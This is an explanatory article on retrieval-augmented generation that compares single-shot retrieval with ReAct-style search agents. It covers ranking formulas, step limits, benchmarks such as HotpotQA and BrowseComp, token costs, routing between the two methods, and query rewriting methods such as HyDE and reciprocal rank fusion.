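# Search agents and single-shot retrieval: how step limits, query rewriting and stopping affect answer quality

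## How single-shot retrieval and search agents work

Without retrieval, a language model can answer only from what it learned in training. That leaves out recent events and private documents, and the model often makes up plausible answers when it lacks the information. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. A program fetches documents relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, and the model then writes its answer.

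In single-shot retrieval, the simple form of RAG, the program searches once and the model answers once. A search agent, the open-ended form, is a language model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to answer, so one question may take one search and another twenty. The difference matters most for multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more documents, because you often need one fact to know what to search for next.

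### One search, one answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and builds an index that lets it find matching passages quickly.

A keyword index lists, for every word, the passages that contain it. The standard way to rank those passages is a formula called BM25, which scores a passage $D$ against a question $Q$ by adding up a contribution from each word $w$ of the question:

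$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{w\in Q}\text{IDF}(w)\cdot\frac{f(w,D)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,D)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,|D|/L\right)}$$

Here $f(w,D)$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in passage $D$, $|D|$ is the passage's length, and $L$ is the average passage length. $\text{IDF}(w)$ is large for words that few passages contain, so "Kazan" adds far more to the score than "director". The constant $k_1$, usually between 1.2 and 2, limits how much each further repetition adds, and $b$, usually 0.75, controls the penalty for long passages.

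The alternative is to match by meaning. A neural network trained to place texts on similar subjects close together turns each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers or more. The program embeds the question in the same way and takes the nearest passages. Embeddings can match a question to a passage that uses different words, but BM25 is hard to beat on names and part numbers. Many systems run both and merge the rankings.

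Whatever the ranking method, the program then takes the top $k$ passages, commonly three to twenty, and puts them in the prompt with the question. Li, Verga and colleagues (2024), in *ALR²*, a paper on answering questions from long texts, set out the whole procedure in one line:

$$p(y\mid q)=\sum_{z}p(z\mid q)\;p(y\mid z,q)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $y$ is the answer and $z$ is a retrieved passage. Either factor can lead to a wrong answer, because the retriever may miss the right passage or the model may misread it. The method's main restriction is that the choice of $z$ depends on $q$ alone, so nothing in the passages can influence what the program searches for.

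### The ReAct loop

Search agents remove that restriction by using the results of one search to plan the next. Most follow a pattern that *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The name combines "reasoning" and "acting".

At time $t$, an ordinary agent has a history $c_t=(o_1,a_1,\ldots,o_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$ of observations $o$ and actions $a$, and it picks its next action from a set $\mathcal{A}$. ReAct also lets the agent write free text. If $\mathcal{L}$ stands for every possible piece of text, the agent now chooses from $\mathcal{A}\cup\mathcal{L}$. A piece of text chosen this way, written $\hat{a}_t$, is a thought, which changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. It is only added to the history, giving $c_{t+1}=(c_t,\hat{a}_t)$, so it can help only by affecting what the model writes afterward.

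For question answering, Yao and colleagues gave the model three outward actions on Wikipedia. The action search[entity] returns the first five sentences of the page with that name or, if no such page exists, five similar titles. With lookup[string] the model gets the next sentence on the page that contains the string, much like Ctrl+F in a browser. And finish[answer] ends the run. Around the model sits a harness, the program that runs its searches, keeps its history and enforces limits. The loop goes like this:

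1. The harness opens the history with the instructions, any worked examples and the question.
2. The model reads the whole history and writes a thought and an action.
3. If the action is finish, the harness returns the answer and the run is over.
4. Otherwise the harness carries out the search or lookup and adds the thought, the action and the observation to the history.
5. If the run has reached its step limit, the harness stops it. If not, the loop returns to point 2.

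One pass through the loop is a step, and the full record of a run is its trajectory. Papers also report the number of turns, tool calls or search calls, and these counts can differ. For example, a run of four steps may contain three searches, because the agent gives its answer in the last step.

Because the model reads the entire history at every step, the total number of tokens (word fragments) it reads grows faster than the number of steps. If the opening prompt has $n$ tokens and each step adds $m$, the model reads $nT+mT(T-1)/2$ tokens over $T$ steps. With $n$ and $m$ both at 1,000, it reads 10,000 tokens over four steps and 36,000 over eight. Providers often charge less for text the model has already processed, but the history still takes up room in the context window, the most text a model can take in at once.

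A run ends normally when the model calls finish. It can also hit the step limit, run out of time or fill the context window, and a run that ends in any of these ways without an answer is an unfinished run. The simplest way to handle an unfinished run is to return no answer. According to an older documentation page for DSPy, a Python framework for building programs out of model calls, DSPy's *ReAct* module had a default limit of five steps and returned an empty string if a run reached the limit without finishing. Other harnesses require a forced answer, which the model gives from the evidence gathered so far without searching further.

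### One question, both methods

Yao and colleagues illustrate the loop with a question that asks which device, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program that the remote first worked with. Answering it takes two Wikipedia pages. The page on the remote names the program, a media player called Front Row, which the question doesn't mention. The page on Front Row lists two ways to control it, the Apple Remote and the keyboard function keys, so the answer is the function keys.

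The DSPy page prints a run on the same question, and its first search is close to single-shot retrieval. The query is just the question's clause about the program, and the search tool returns three passages, from the pages on the Apple Remote, iTunes Remote and the Siri Remote. These give a model the name Front Row but nothing about what else controls it. They also offer a plausible wrong answer, the Siri Remote, which is a later device for the Apple TV. In *TIMA* (2026), a paper on memory for agents, a search for the remote's original program also ranked the Siri Remote page first. When Li and colleagues had a model called Command-R extract the relevant facts from one long text, without an index, it produced a false statement that the Siri Remote also works with Front Row and based its answer on it. The single search might have succeeded with a larger $k$, since the Front Row page mentions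 the Apple Remote and probably ranks somewhat lower.

In the ReAct run, the first thought set the task of finding the program, and a search for "Apple Remote" returned the sentences that name Front Row. The model then searched for "Front Row", but Wikipedia had no page with that exact title, so the tool returned a list of similar titles, including "Front Row (software)". In the third step, the model wrote that the search had failed and searched for the longer title. That page gave the function keys, and the model finished in the fourth step. A version without thoughts also made three searches but answered incorrectly.

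The rewording in the third step may be partly imitation rather than reasoning about a setback, because two of the six worked examples in the prompt reword a search in nearly the same way. In one, a search for "Adam Clayton Powell" finds no page, and the next search is for "Adam Clayton Powell (film)". In the other, "High Plains" turns out to be ambiguous, and the next search is for "High Plains (United States)".

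A loop also doesn't guarantee the right answer. In DSPy's run, the model searched a second time, for devices that can control Front Row, and the Front Row page was the top result. The model still wrongly answered with the Apple Remote and the Siri Remote. The printed history also contains a made-up observation right after the second query, apparently because the model kept writing after its action instead of waiting for the real results. Harnesses commonly stop the output after each action to prevent this.

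### Scoring answers and searches

Exact match, the oldest measure of short answers, is the share of answers that equal the reference answer, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. If the reference is "keyboard function keys", the answer "the function keys on the keyboard" scores zero. Exact match takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it penalizes harmless differences in wording. The common replacement is an LLM judge, a second language model that receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer and decides whether the two answers agree. It accepts paraphrases but makes its own mistakes, and scores from different judges or judging prompts are not strictly comparable.

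Other measures grade the search rather than the answer. They require gold evidence, the documents that annotators marked as sufficient to answer the question. Recall is the fraction of the gold evidence that the search found. For the Apple Remote question, the gold evidence is two pages, and DSPy's first search returned one of them, so its recall was 0.5.

NDCG@10 (normalized discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results) also depends on the order of the results. A gold document at rank $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, so rank 1 earns 1 and rank 5 earns 0.39. The scorer adds up these gains for the top ten and divides by the total for a perfect ordering. If the Apple Remote page came first and the Front Row page fifth, the score would be $(1+0.39)/(1+0.63)$, or about 0.85. The score would drop to 0.79 if the Front Row page were tenth, and to 0.61 if it were outside the top ten.

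Research on search agents often uses three benchmarks. HotpotQA (2018) contains questions that require reasoning over two or more Wikipedia passages, such as the Apple Remote question. MuSiQue (2022) chains single-hop questions into questions of two to four hops and uses filters to remove those that a model could answer by a shortcut. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 1,266 questions whose short answers are very hard to find on the open web but easy to check.

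### The 2022 experiment

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on HotpotQA and on FEVER, which requires a system to label claims as supported by Wikipedia, refuted by it, or lacking enough information there. They used PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, without further training. The prompt included six handwritten example trajectories for HotpotQA and three for FEVER; more examples did not help. They gave the model only the question or claim, so it had to find any evidence itself.

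| Method | Searches? | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | no | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Reasoning without search | no | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Sampled reasoning, majority of 21 answers | no | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting without thoughts | in a loop | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | in a loop | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct, then sampled reasoning if unfinished | in a loop | 35.1 | 62.0 |
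| Sampled reasoning, then ReAct if answers disagree | in a loop, for some questions | 34.2 | 64.6 |

On HotpotQA, ReAct did slightly worse than the same model without search. In a comparison on a sample of 500 HotpotQA questions, GPT-3 scored 30.8 with ReAct and PaLM scored 29.4. PaLM's score on this sample was two points above its main result, which is as large as the gap between ReAct and reasoning without search. All the prompted methods were far behind specialized systems, the best of which scored 67.5 on HotpotQA after training on about 140,000 examples, according to Yao and Cao's (2022) summary for Google's research blog.

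None of the baselines used single-shot retrieval. Each one either did not search or searched in a loop, so the experiment cannot show whether a loop beats one good search. The search tool was also deliberately weak. It mostly needed the exact name of a page, which was meant to force the model to find information by reasoning.

The step limits were seven for HotpotQA and five for FEVER, because more steps brought no improvement. Among runs with correct answers, only 0.84% took all seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% took all five on FEVER, which is good evidence that successful runs were short. These figures exclude unsuccessful runs and come from a single model with a poor search tool, so builders today test limits again on their own agents.

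The fallback row gives a rough estimate of how many ReAct runs ended without an answer. When a run reached the step limit without one, the harness switched to sampled reasoning, in which the model wrote 21 chains of reasoning without search and the harness took the most common answer. This raised exact match on HotpotQA from 27.4 to 35.1. Because the fallback applies only to unfinished runs, which would otherwise have scored zero, at least 7.7% of runs must have ended without an answer. Sampled reasoning gets about a third of all questions right, so if the unfinished questions were no harder than average, the share of unfinished runs was closer to a quarter.

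To see why runs failed, the team hand-labelled 50 correct and 50 incorrect HotpotQA trajectories each for ReAct and for reasoning without search. Reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, including runs where the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions, which newer agents still do. Another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering. The remaining 29% were correct answers worded differently from the reference, so exact match noticeably understated ReAct's accuracy. None of ReAct's failures came from invented facts, compared with 56% for reasoning without search, which is the clearest benefit of searching in the experiment.

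Training also produced the behavior better than prompting did. With the smaller PaLM models, ReAct was the worst of four methods when only prompted and the best after training on 3,000 successful trajectories.

ReAct's larger gains came on planning tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati, 2024) found that success in one such task, a text game of household chores, depended mainly on prompt examples that closely resembled the task and little on the thoughts themselves. An extended version, *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?* (Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati, 2025), added a simulated web shop, but neither study tested searching for documents to answer a question.

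## When one retrieval is enough and when a search loop helps

The 2022 ReAct experiment had no single-shot baseline, but several experiments from 2025 and 2026 do. In these, agents did much better on questions where one search result tells you what to look for next. On questions that a single passage answers, one well-built retrieval did about as well and the model read far less text. A reasonable starting point for each type of question is:

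| Type of question | Example | Start with |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | What is the notice period in this lease? | One search with a reranker |
| Multi-hop, and the question names every subject | Which of these two bridges opened first? | One search per subject, or one search with a larger $k$ |
| Multi-hop, and you must first find a subject | How many people live in the town where the firm's founder was born? | A search agent |
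| Vague, or worded unlike the documents | Why do my houseplants go pale every spring? | One search with a rewritten question, then an agent if that fails |
| Spread over several sources | Which regional offices changed their fees last year? | One large retrieval, or several searches at once |

A reranker is a second model that reads each initial result together with the question and reorders the results. A search loop can make up for some bad rankings, but a better retriever is often cheaper. A single search makes more sense when the budget is tight or the user wants a quick answer.

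### When the second query depends on the first result

The question about the founder's town needs three documents. One names the founder, a second gives her birthplace, and a third gives the town's population. Single-shot retrieval ranks every document by how well it matches the question, and the third matches badly because it mentions neither the firm nor the founder. Thousands of pages about other towns use the same words about population. A better ranking formula would not help much, because only the second document connects the founder to the town. An agent that has read that document can search for the town by name.

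A larger $k$ can replace a second search whenever the second document shares distinctive words or a subject with the question, as the Front Row page does with the Apple Remote question. But it also lengthens the prompt and adds irrelevant passages.

You can also connect the documents in advance, as GraphRAG systems do. They extract entities and relations and link them in a graph, so one retrieval can return connected facts. According to *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (2026), a single retrieval by embeddings was effective on general questions, but graph retrieval beat it by an average of 27.23 points on multi-hop questions. Adding a search loop improved embedding retrieval on most of the datasets, but not on MuSiQue. Graph retrieval still led by 26.59 points, so it must have gained from the loop as well.

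Searching in stages can help even when the model could have had all the evidence at once. In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), a model answered some scientific multi-hop questions correctly when it retrieved evidence step by step, but not when its prompt contained all the gold evidence. Long prompts were only part of the reason. Many of these questions had just 150 to 800 tokens of evidence, about as much as the questions the model got right with everything in the prompt. The paper attributes the gain to each step giving the model less to read and a partial answer to build on. The step-by-step runs also produced more output, so some of the gain may come from more reasoning.

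### One large retrieval or several small ones

*Fishing for Answers* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares one larger retrieval with repeated small ones on 1,000 questions about more than 40,000 government documents. The paper sorts the questions into four levels. A direct search should find the evidence at levels 1 and 2, while levels 3 and 4 require some reasoning about what to search for. The main experiments used the model Qwen3-32B, and an LLM judge scored the answers out of 100.

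The baseline was one search that returned the top five passages. Lin and colleagues found that 48% of its failures came from missing the passage with the answer. Their larger retrieval drops the fixed $k$ and fills a token budget, for example 32,000 tokens. If passage $i$ has relevance $r_i$ and length $t_i$, and $x_i$ is 1 when the program includes it and 0 otherwise, the program tries to

$$\text{maximize}\;\sum_i r_i x_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i t_i x_i\le T_{\max}$$

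In practice this favors passages with high relevance per token. A filter with simple rules then drops passages whose years, places or names don't fit the question and adds some that do. The competing agent could take up to five turns and retrieve five passages per search.

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, top 5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
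| One search, filling the token budget | 90.0 | 91.0 | 85.5 | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| The same, with the filter | 92.0 | 93.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |
| Agent, unaided | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Agent with two fixes | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

The unaided agent did better than the baseline on the harder questions but worse on the easy ones, partly because it reworded questions that were already fine. For example, when a user asked whether they could still recover housing fund contributions three years after leaving a company, the agent searched for the conditions for withdrawing money. ReAct also did worse than single-pass retrieval in tests on visual documents, for reasons that have more to do with long runs.

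The first fix was to search for the user's original wording alongside the agent's first query, which helped most on the easy questions. The second was to let the agent delete irrelevant passages from its history, which helped most on the hard ones. Lin and colleagues had noticed that the agent searched less when it already had a lot to read. When they tested this by giving it incomplete evidence padded with irrelevant passages, it searched again 95% of the time with 3,000 tokens of results and 25% of the time with 12,000.

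The final scores of 91.0 and 90.0 are effectively a tie, because the top-5 baseline with Qwen3-32B scores from 75.0 to 81.0 in different tables of the paper, partly depending on whether the model reasons before answering. The filter also needs documents with usable dates and places. Without the filter, the large retrieval scored 87.5.

Combining a large first retrieval with repeated searches didn't work. When the agent's first search returned a large set of passages, the model deleted useful ones, in one case nine out of ten, including the passage it needed. Without the deletion tool, it rarely searched again and scored about the same as the single large retrieval. Lin and colleagues recommend the large retrieval if the token budget allows it, because it is faster, and repeated small searches if the token budget is limited and users can wait.

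### A fixed pipeline against an agent with one tool

*Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case against using an agent by default. It compares plain RAG, a fixed pipeline and an agent. In the pipeline, a router decides whether a query needs a search, a rewriter rewords it, a retriever fetches 20 documents and a reranker sorts them. The agent's only tool is retrieval, and at each step it chooses whether to search or answer.

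The four datasets were FIQA (financial questions), NQ (general questions), CQADupStack-English (finding earlier forum posts about the same grammar problem) and FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia). The routing test used 500 queries per dataset, half of them off-topic, and left out NQ because almost any question is on-topic there. The pipeline's router compared each query with labelled examples, while the agent chose whether to use its tool.

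| Test | Measure | Plain RAG | Pipeline | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, FIQA | F1 | 66.7 | 95.7 | 98.8 |
| Routing, CQADupStack | F1 | 66.7 | 96.6 | 99.8 |
| Routing, FEVER | F1 | 66.7 | 87.9 | 64.6 |
| Document selection, FIQA and CQADupStack | NDCG@10 | 45.5 | 49.5 | 43.9 |
| FIQA answers, Qwen3-0.6B | % judged correct | not tested | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| FIQA answers, Qwen3-4B | % judged correct | not tested | 90.9 | 87.3 |
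| FIQA answers, Qwen3-8B | % judged correct | not tested | 93.7 | 91.0 |
| FIQA answers, Qwen3-32B | % judged correct | not tested | 95.5 | 91.8 |

F1 combines precision ($P$), here the share of searches that were for on-topic queries, with recall ($R$), the share of on-topic queries that led to a search. The agent was nearly perfect on finance and grammar, where it is easy to tell what belongs, and it needed no labelled examples. On FEVER its F1 was 64.6 and its recall only 49.3. Since $F_1=2PR/(P+R)$, its precision was about 94%. The agent therefore rarely searched unnecessarily, but it skipped the search for about half of the claims it was supposed to check, probably because general facts look like something a model already knows. This is under-searching, meaning that the agent answers before it has found the evidence it needs. Ferrazzi and colleagues attribute the low recall to unnecessary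 searches, but those would lower precision, not recall.

In the document test, the pipeline scored 48.0 with its reranker alone and 49.5 with rewriting added, while the agent scored slightly below plain RAG. The agent searched a second time in only 10% of cases, and when it did, 53% of the documents on average were the same as before. The agent had no reranker, so the comparison mostly measures what a reranker adds, and Ferrazzi and colleagues suggest giving agents one. They also scored only the agent's last search, ignoring anything useful from earlier searches. The agent's only clear advantage in retrieval was its flexible rewriting.

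Both systems improved at a similar rate with larger models. With the smallest model the agent gave better answers, but from 4B parameters upward the pipeline led by about three to four points on FIQA. An LLM judge graded these answers without a reference answer, so small differences are uncertain. On CQADupStack the judge only compared larger models with smaller ones within each system, so those results don't show which system is better.

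The agent read 2.7 to 3.9 times as many input tokens as the pipeline with the Qwen models, and 2.2 to 3.0 times as many with GPT-4.1-nano. It took about 1.4 to 1.5 times as long to respond on average, but this varied from slightly faster than the pipeline to more than twice as long. The agent reads more partly because one model call decides that the evidence is sufficient and another writes the answer, and both read the documents.

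This is good evidence for questions where one search is usually enough, but weak evidence for harder ones. The datasets average between 1.2 and 2.6 relevant documents per query and mostly don't require combining them in sequence. The agent took at most three turns and couldn't open a document or search inside it. The models were also fairly small and from 2025.

### Multi-hop and web questions

The results are very different when questions need several documents. In *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared answering after one retrieval with a loop in which the same model could search, look at short results and open whole pages. They used Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, which its developers trained for long searches. Each search returned up to five results, and the loop could run for up to 100 steps. They tested the model on versions of HotpotQA and MuSiQue, and on BrowseComp-Plus,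 which has 830 very hard web questions and a fixed collection of about 100,000 pages.

| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single retrieval | 30.3 | 11.0 | 6.9 |
| Best search-and-visit loop | 43.7 | 26.1 | 36.5 |
| Model calls per question in that loop | 15.9 | 28.7 | 65.7 |

The scores are exact match for the first two datasets and an LLM judge's verdict for the third. The loop scored higher on all three, but for different reasons. On HotpotQA, the single retrieval found at least one gold page for 90.1% of questions, against 95.2% for the loop, so the loop's advantage there must come mainly from finding the remaining pages or from using them better. On BrowseComp-Plus, the single retrieval found a gold page for only 9.0% of questions and the loop for 57.7%, so most of the gain came from finding any relevant page.

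An agent that searches in a loop also has to be selective about what it reads. When Wang and colleagues put the full text of every search result into the history, the agent scored at most 13.6 on BrowseComp-Plus and read about twice as much distinct text as the version that chose which pages to open. Their system, which fetches single sections and lets the agent require certain words or dates, scored 37.2 and read 20.7% less text than the best search-and-visit loop.

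The choice of model probably favors the loop, since Tongyi-DeepResearch wasn't trained to answer after a single retrieval. But the loop's advantage also appears with an ordinary model. In *Dissecting Agentic RAG*, Shaikh (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 HotpotQA questions and got 53.2% exact match from a full agentic pipeline, against 43.1% from a single retrieval by embeddings. Splitting questions into sub-questions and reranking the results each contributed to the ten-point gain. Two rounds of retrieval achieved 95% of the gain from five. *Beyond Static Retrieval* (2025) reports a similar pattern for graph retrieval, where the second round brought a large improvement and later rounds added little.

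On web benchmarks, a model may also already suspect the answer. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes a cluster of BrowseComp questions that agents settled in very few turns, using one or two searches to confirm a guess from memory. On new questions built to prevent this, the cluster largely disappears and runs get longer. BrowseComp-Plus takes its questions from BrowseComp, so some of the loop's success there may come from confirming such guesses, and that part wouldn't carry over to your company's private documents.

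### How much of the gain is due to a weak retriever

*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest advantage for an agent over a single search, but much of it reflects how poorly the single search performed. The Microsoft system lets a model search a company's documents, look for terms inside one of them, open it at a chosen line and summarize its findings. On BRIGHT, a benchmark of long questions from StackExchange forums, the relevant pages often share few words with the question. A single search ranked a relevant page first for 8.4% of questions, and the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, did so for 49.6%.

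The company search engine used for both scores trades accuracy for speed and scale. The best embedding model scored 27.8 with a single search, so a better retriever alone would have closed almost half of the gap. The remaining 22 points are still a large gain and a better estimate of what the loop adds for vague or oddly worded questions.

On FinanceBench, which asks about company filings, the agent with GPT-5-mini answered 92.0% of questions correctly. The same model scored 94.0% when given the right pages, and the traditional RAG baseline scored 24.2%. Each question concerns a single document, but these documents average 143 pages. So a question about one source may still need an agent if the source is long enough that the model has to search within it.

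The agent did badly on one part of BRIGHT, where each question has about seven relevant documents. Suresh and colleagues think their system goes too deep into a few documents instead of covering more. The measure exaggerates the problem because it counts only one document per question. Still, the result is a reason to try a broad retrieval first for questions whose evidence is spread across many documents.

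A perfect retriever would make most searching unnecessary. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which introduced the benchmark of that name, reports that GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly when its prompt contained all the relevant documents and 14.58% when it had to search with BM25. No real retriever comes close to perfect, but the gap shows how much better retrieval could improve answers.

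Several other tests suggest that better first queries can provide much of the benefit of a search loop. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) tested ways of matching facts to entries in a classification scheme. Repeated searching beat a weak single search, as in earlier work, but didn't beat several different searches run in parallel. Over 2,509 facts, the share of correct entries among the top 50 barely changed with repeated searching, from 0.550 after the first round to 0.544 at the end. Final accuracy was 0.226 with repeated searching and 0.255 with parallel searches.

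*Small Agents with Semantic Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern for finding the files that a software bug affects. An agent limited to one turn wrote queries shorter than the full bug report, ran two of them on average, and beat direct retrieval by 2.19 and 4.46 points on two benchmarks. The real advantage was larger, because the baseline was scored on the best possible selection from its top ten files. An agent allowed up to ten turns did better still but averaged only 2.06 searches, so more searching can explain little of its extra gain.

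For claims that a page or two can settle, extra model calls may add almost no new evidence. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) compared a single pass with a method that averaged 4.6 model calls per claim on 66 FEVER claims. The multi-call method found complete evidence for two claims where the single pass had not, but failed to find it for one where the single pass had.

An agent has an advantage when you can't predict what people will ask. According to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), the top method on the BRIGHT leaderboard did much worse than an agent on a second benchmark, while the same agent, unchanged, was competitive on both.

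### What each extra search costs

The earlier formula for the tokens an agent reads counted steps, but for a comparison with single-shot retrieval it is easier to count searches. Suppose the opening prompt has $p$ tokens and each search adds $r$, including the thought and query that led to it. An agent that makes $T$ searches makes $T+1$ model calls, one per search and one for the answer, and rereads the history each time, so the total is

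$$\sum_{i=0}^{T}(p+ir)=(T+1)\,p+\frac{r\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $p=1{,}000$ and $r=2{,}000$, a search loop uses 4,000 input tokens for one search and 121,000 for ten. Single-shot retrieval uses $p+r$, or 3,000, because the program searches without calling the model first.

Real runs fit this fairly well. In Wang and colleagues' BM25 loop on BrowseComp-Plus, the model processed about 68,000 distinct tokens per question over 64 calls. If the history grows evenly, an average call reads about half of those, for a total of roughly 2.2 million tokens, compared with a measured 2.39 million. The agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* used 764,100 input tokens per query and only 5,800 output tokens.

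Prompt caching makes the rereading cheaper. The provider stores its work on the start of a prompt and charges less when the next call begins with exactly the same text. If a cached token costs a fraction $c$ of a new one, the total becomes

$$p+rT+c\left(pT+\frac{r\,T(T-1)}{2}\right)$$

For ten searches, 21,000 tokens are new and 100,000 are repeats. At $c=0.1$, a common discount, the run costs as much as 31,000 full-price tokens, or about ten times the single-shot cost, compared with forty times without caching. Some providers charge extra to store the text. Caching works only while the earlier history stays the same, so if an agent deletes old passages, as Lin and colleagues' agent does, the model must reprocess everything after the deletion at full price.

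Caching does little to reduce delay, because each call still has to wait for the results of the previous search. Sending several queries at once helps more. When Suresh and colleagues allowed up to five queries per search, the agent needed an average of 4.79 tool calls, compared with 6.79 when it could send only one query per search. Accuracy was about the same.

If your token budget per question is very small, retrieving once and answering is the only option. Nolasque, Grey and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Costs Tokens*, tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 financial questions at 14 token budgets, counting each input token as 0.17 of an output token to reflect its price. One system retrieved once and answered once. The other planned its queries, checked its answer and, at larger budgets, could repair it. At 1,000 tokens the single-retrieval system got 18% right and the planner 0.1%, because planning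 used up the budget. At 1,500 tokens the planner led by 24% to 20.6%, and at the largest budgets by about 44% to 40%. The planner wrote its queries before seeing any results, so the comparison measures the value of planning and checking more than that of a search loop. The single-retrieval system also improved a great deal just by reading more retrieved text.

### Using an agent only for the questions that need it

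Most collections of real questions include some that one retrieval can answer and some that benefit from a search loop, so you don't have to choose one method for all of them. With the token counts above and no caching, sending every question to a ten-search agent uses 121,000 input tokens per question. If a router sends only one question in ten to the agent and the rest to single-shot retrieval, the average falls to 14,800. Suresh and colleagues route questions this way in trials before full release and report good early signs, but no figures.

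If a simple RAG system keeps getting more elaborate to handle rare or complex questions, the UK government's March 2026 guidance, *AI Insights*, suggests considering an agent for those questions only. It also warns that an agent may loop without getting closer to an answer, and recommends clear rules for stopping.

When the router sends an easy question to the agent, the wasted tokens show up on the bill. The opposite mistake is harder to notice, because single-shot retrieval can give a confident answer to a multi-hop question from only part of the evidence. It is therefore safer to send questions that are hard to classify to the agent, or to let the single-shot system pass a question to the agent when its documents don't contain the answer.

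## Rewriting the question before the first search

People phrase questions for other people rather than for an index. "Why do my houseplants go pale every spring?" is eight words long, while the passage that answers it may be several hundred and use the word "chlorosis" instead of "pale". The question is also ambiguous, since the plants could be short of nutrients, overwatered or bleached by stronger sun. A follow-up question such as "And the fern?" is harder still, because the search needs words that appear only earlier in the conversation.

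Query rewriting turns the user's question into text that retrieves better, usually with one extra model call before the search. Follow-up questions like the one about the fern nearly always need it. For questions that are already complete, rewriting helps keyword search a lot and good embedding models only a little, and it can make the results worse. Searching with both the original question and the rewritten text is usually safer than searching with the rewritten text alone.

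### The main methods

For the houseplant question, the common methods might produce these searches:

| Method | Text the program searches with |
|---|---|
| Search terms | houseplant pale leaves spring cause |
| Synonyms | houseplant indoor plant pale yellow leaves chlorosis spring |
| Hypothetical answer (HyDE) | Pale leaves on indoor plants in spring are often a sign of chlorosis. As the days get longer, the plant grows faster and uses up the nitrogen and iron in its old potting mix. |
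| Sub-questions | What makes houseplant leaves turn pale? What changes for houseplants in spring? |
| Several variants | The original question; yellowing leaves on indoor plants after winter; can spring sun bleach houseplants? |

With BM25, cutting a question down to search terms changes little, because common words like "why" and "do" already have almost no weight. Adding synonyms helps more, since a word that isn't in the query adds nothing to a passage's score.

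HyDE, short for Hypothetical Document Embeddings, comes from Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*. A language model writes $N$ passages $\hat d_1,\ldots,\hat d_N$ that might answer the question. The program embeds each one with the embedding model $f$ and searches with the average:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\hat d_i)$$

Searching with an invented passage means comparing one passage with another, which is easier than comparing a short question with a long passage. Only real documents go into the final prompt. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that the invented passages may contain false details, but expected the embedding to filter out most of them. Query2Doc, a 2023 variant, adds the invented passage to the question instead of searching with the passage alone.

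Splitting a question before the first search works only if you can write every sub-question in advance, which isn't possible for the question about the founder's town.

### Merging several lists of results

If the program runs several searches, it has to combine several rankings, and their scores may not be comparable. Reciprocal rank fusion ignores the scores and uses only the positions. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed it for combining different search systems. Each passage $d$ gets

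$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{i}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_i(d)}$$

where the sum covers every list $i$ that contains the passage. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), which describes an assistant for engineering simulations, uses this formula to merge the results for the original question and three rewrites.

Suppose a guide to chlorosis comes fourth for the houseplant question and second for a variant. Its score is $1/64+1/62$, or 0.032. A page on spring cleaning for houseplants comes first for the original question but is missing from the variant's results, so it scores $1/61$, or 0.016, and ranks below the guide.

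The constant 60 gives neighboring ranks nearly equal scores, so when two lists of ten are merged, any passage on both lists ranks above any passage on only one. After the shared passages, the merged ranking alternates between the two lists. If the lists have little in common, the merged top ten keeps only about the first five from each.

### Training a rewriter on the reader's success

In 2023, most RAG systems searched with the user's exact question. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) added a step before the search and called the result Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. A language model first turns the question into one or more queries, or decides that no search is necessary. Bing then fetches pages, and the reader, ChatGPT, answers from them. In the simplest version, ChatGPT also writes the queries.

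Ma and colleagues then replaced ChatGPT as the rewriter with T5-large, a much smaller model with 770 million parameters, and trained it in two stages:

1. ChatGPT rewrote the training questions. T5 learned to imitate only the rewrites that had led the reader to a correct answer.
2. T5 wrote its own queries, Bing searched, and the reader answered. A reinforcement learning method called PPO then made queries with a high reward more likely.

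The reward was

$$R=\text{EM}+\lambda_f F_1+\lambda_h\,\text{Hit}-\beta\,\text{KL}$$

EM is exact match, scored 1 or 0, and $F_1$ gives partial credit for shared words. Hit is 1 if the retrieved text contains the answer and −1 if it doesn't. KL measures how far the rewriter has drifted from its starting point, and the other symbols are weights. The search engine and the reader stay fixed, so the rewriter learns what works with those particular systems.

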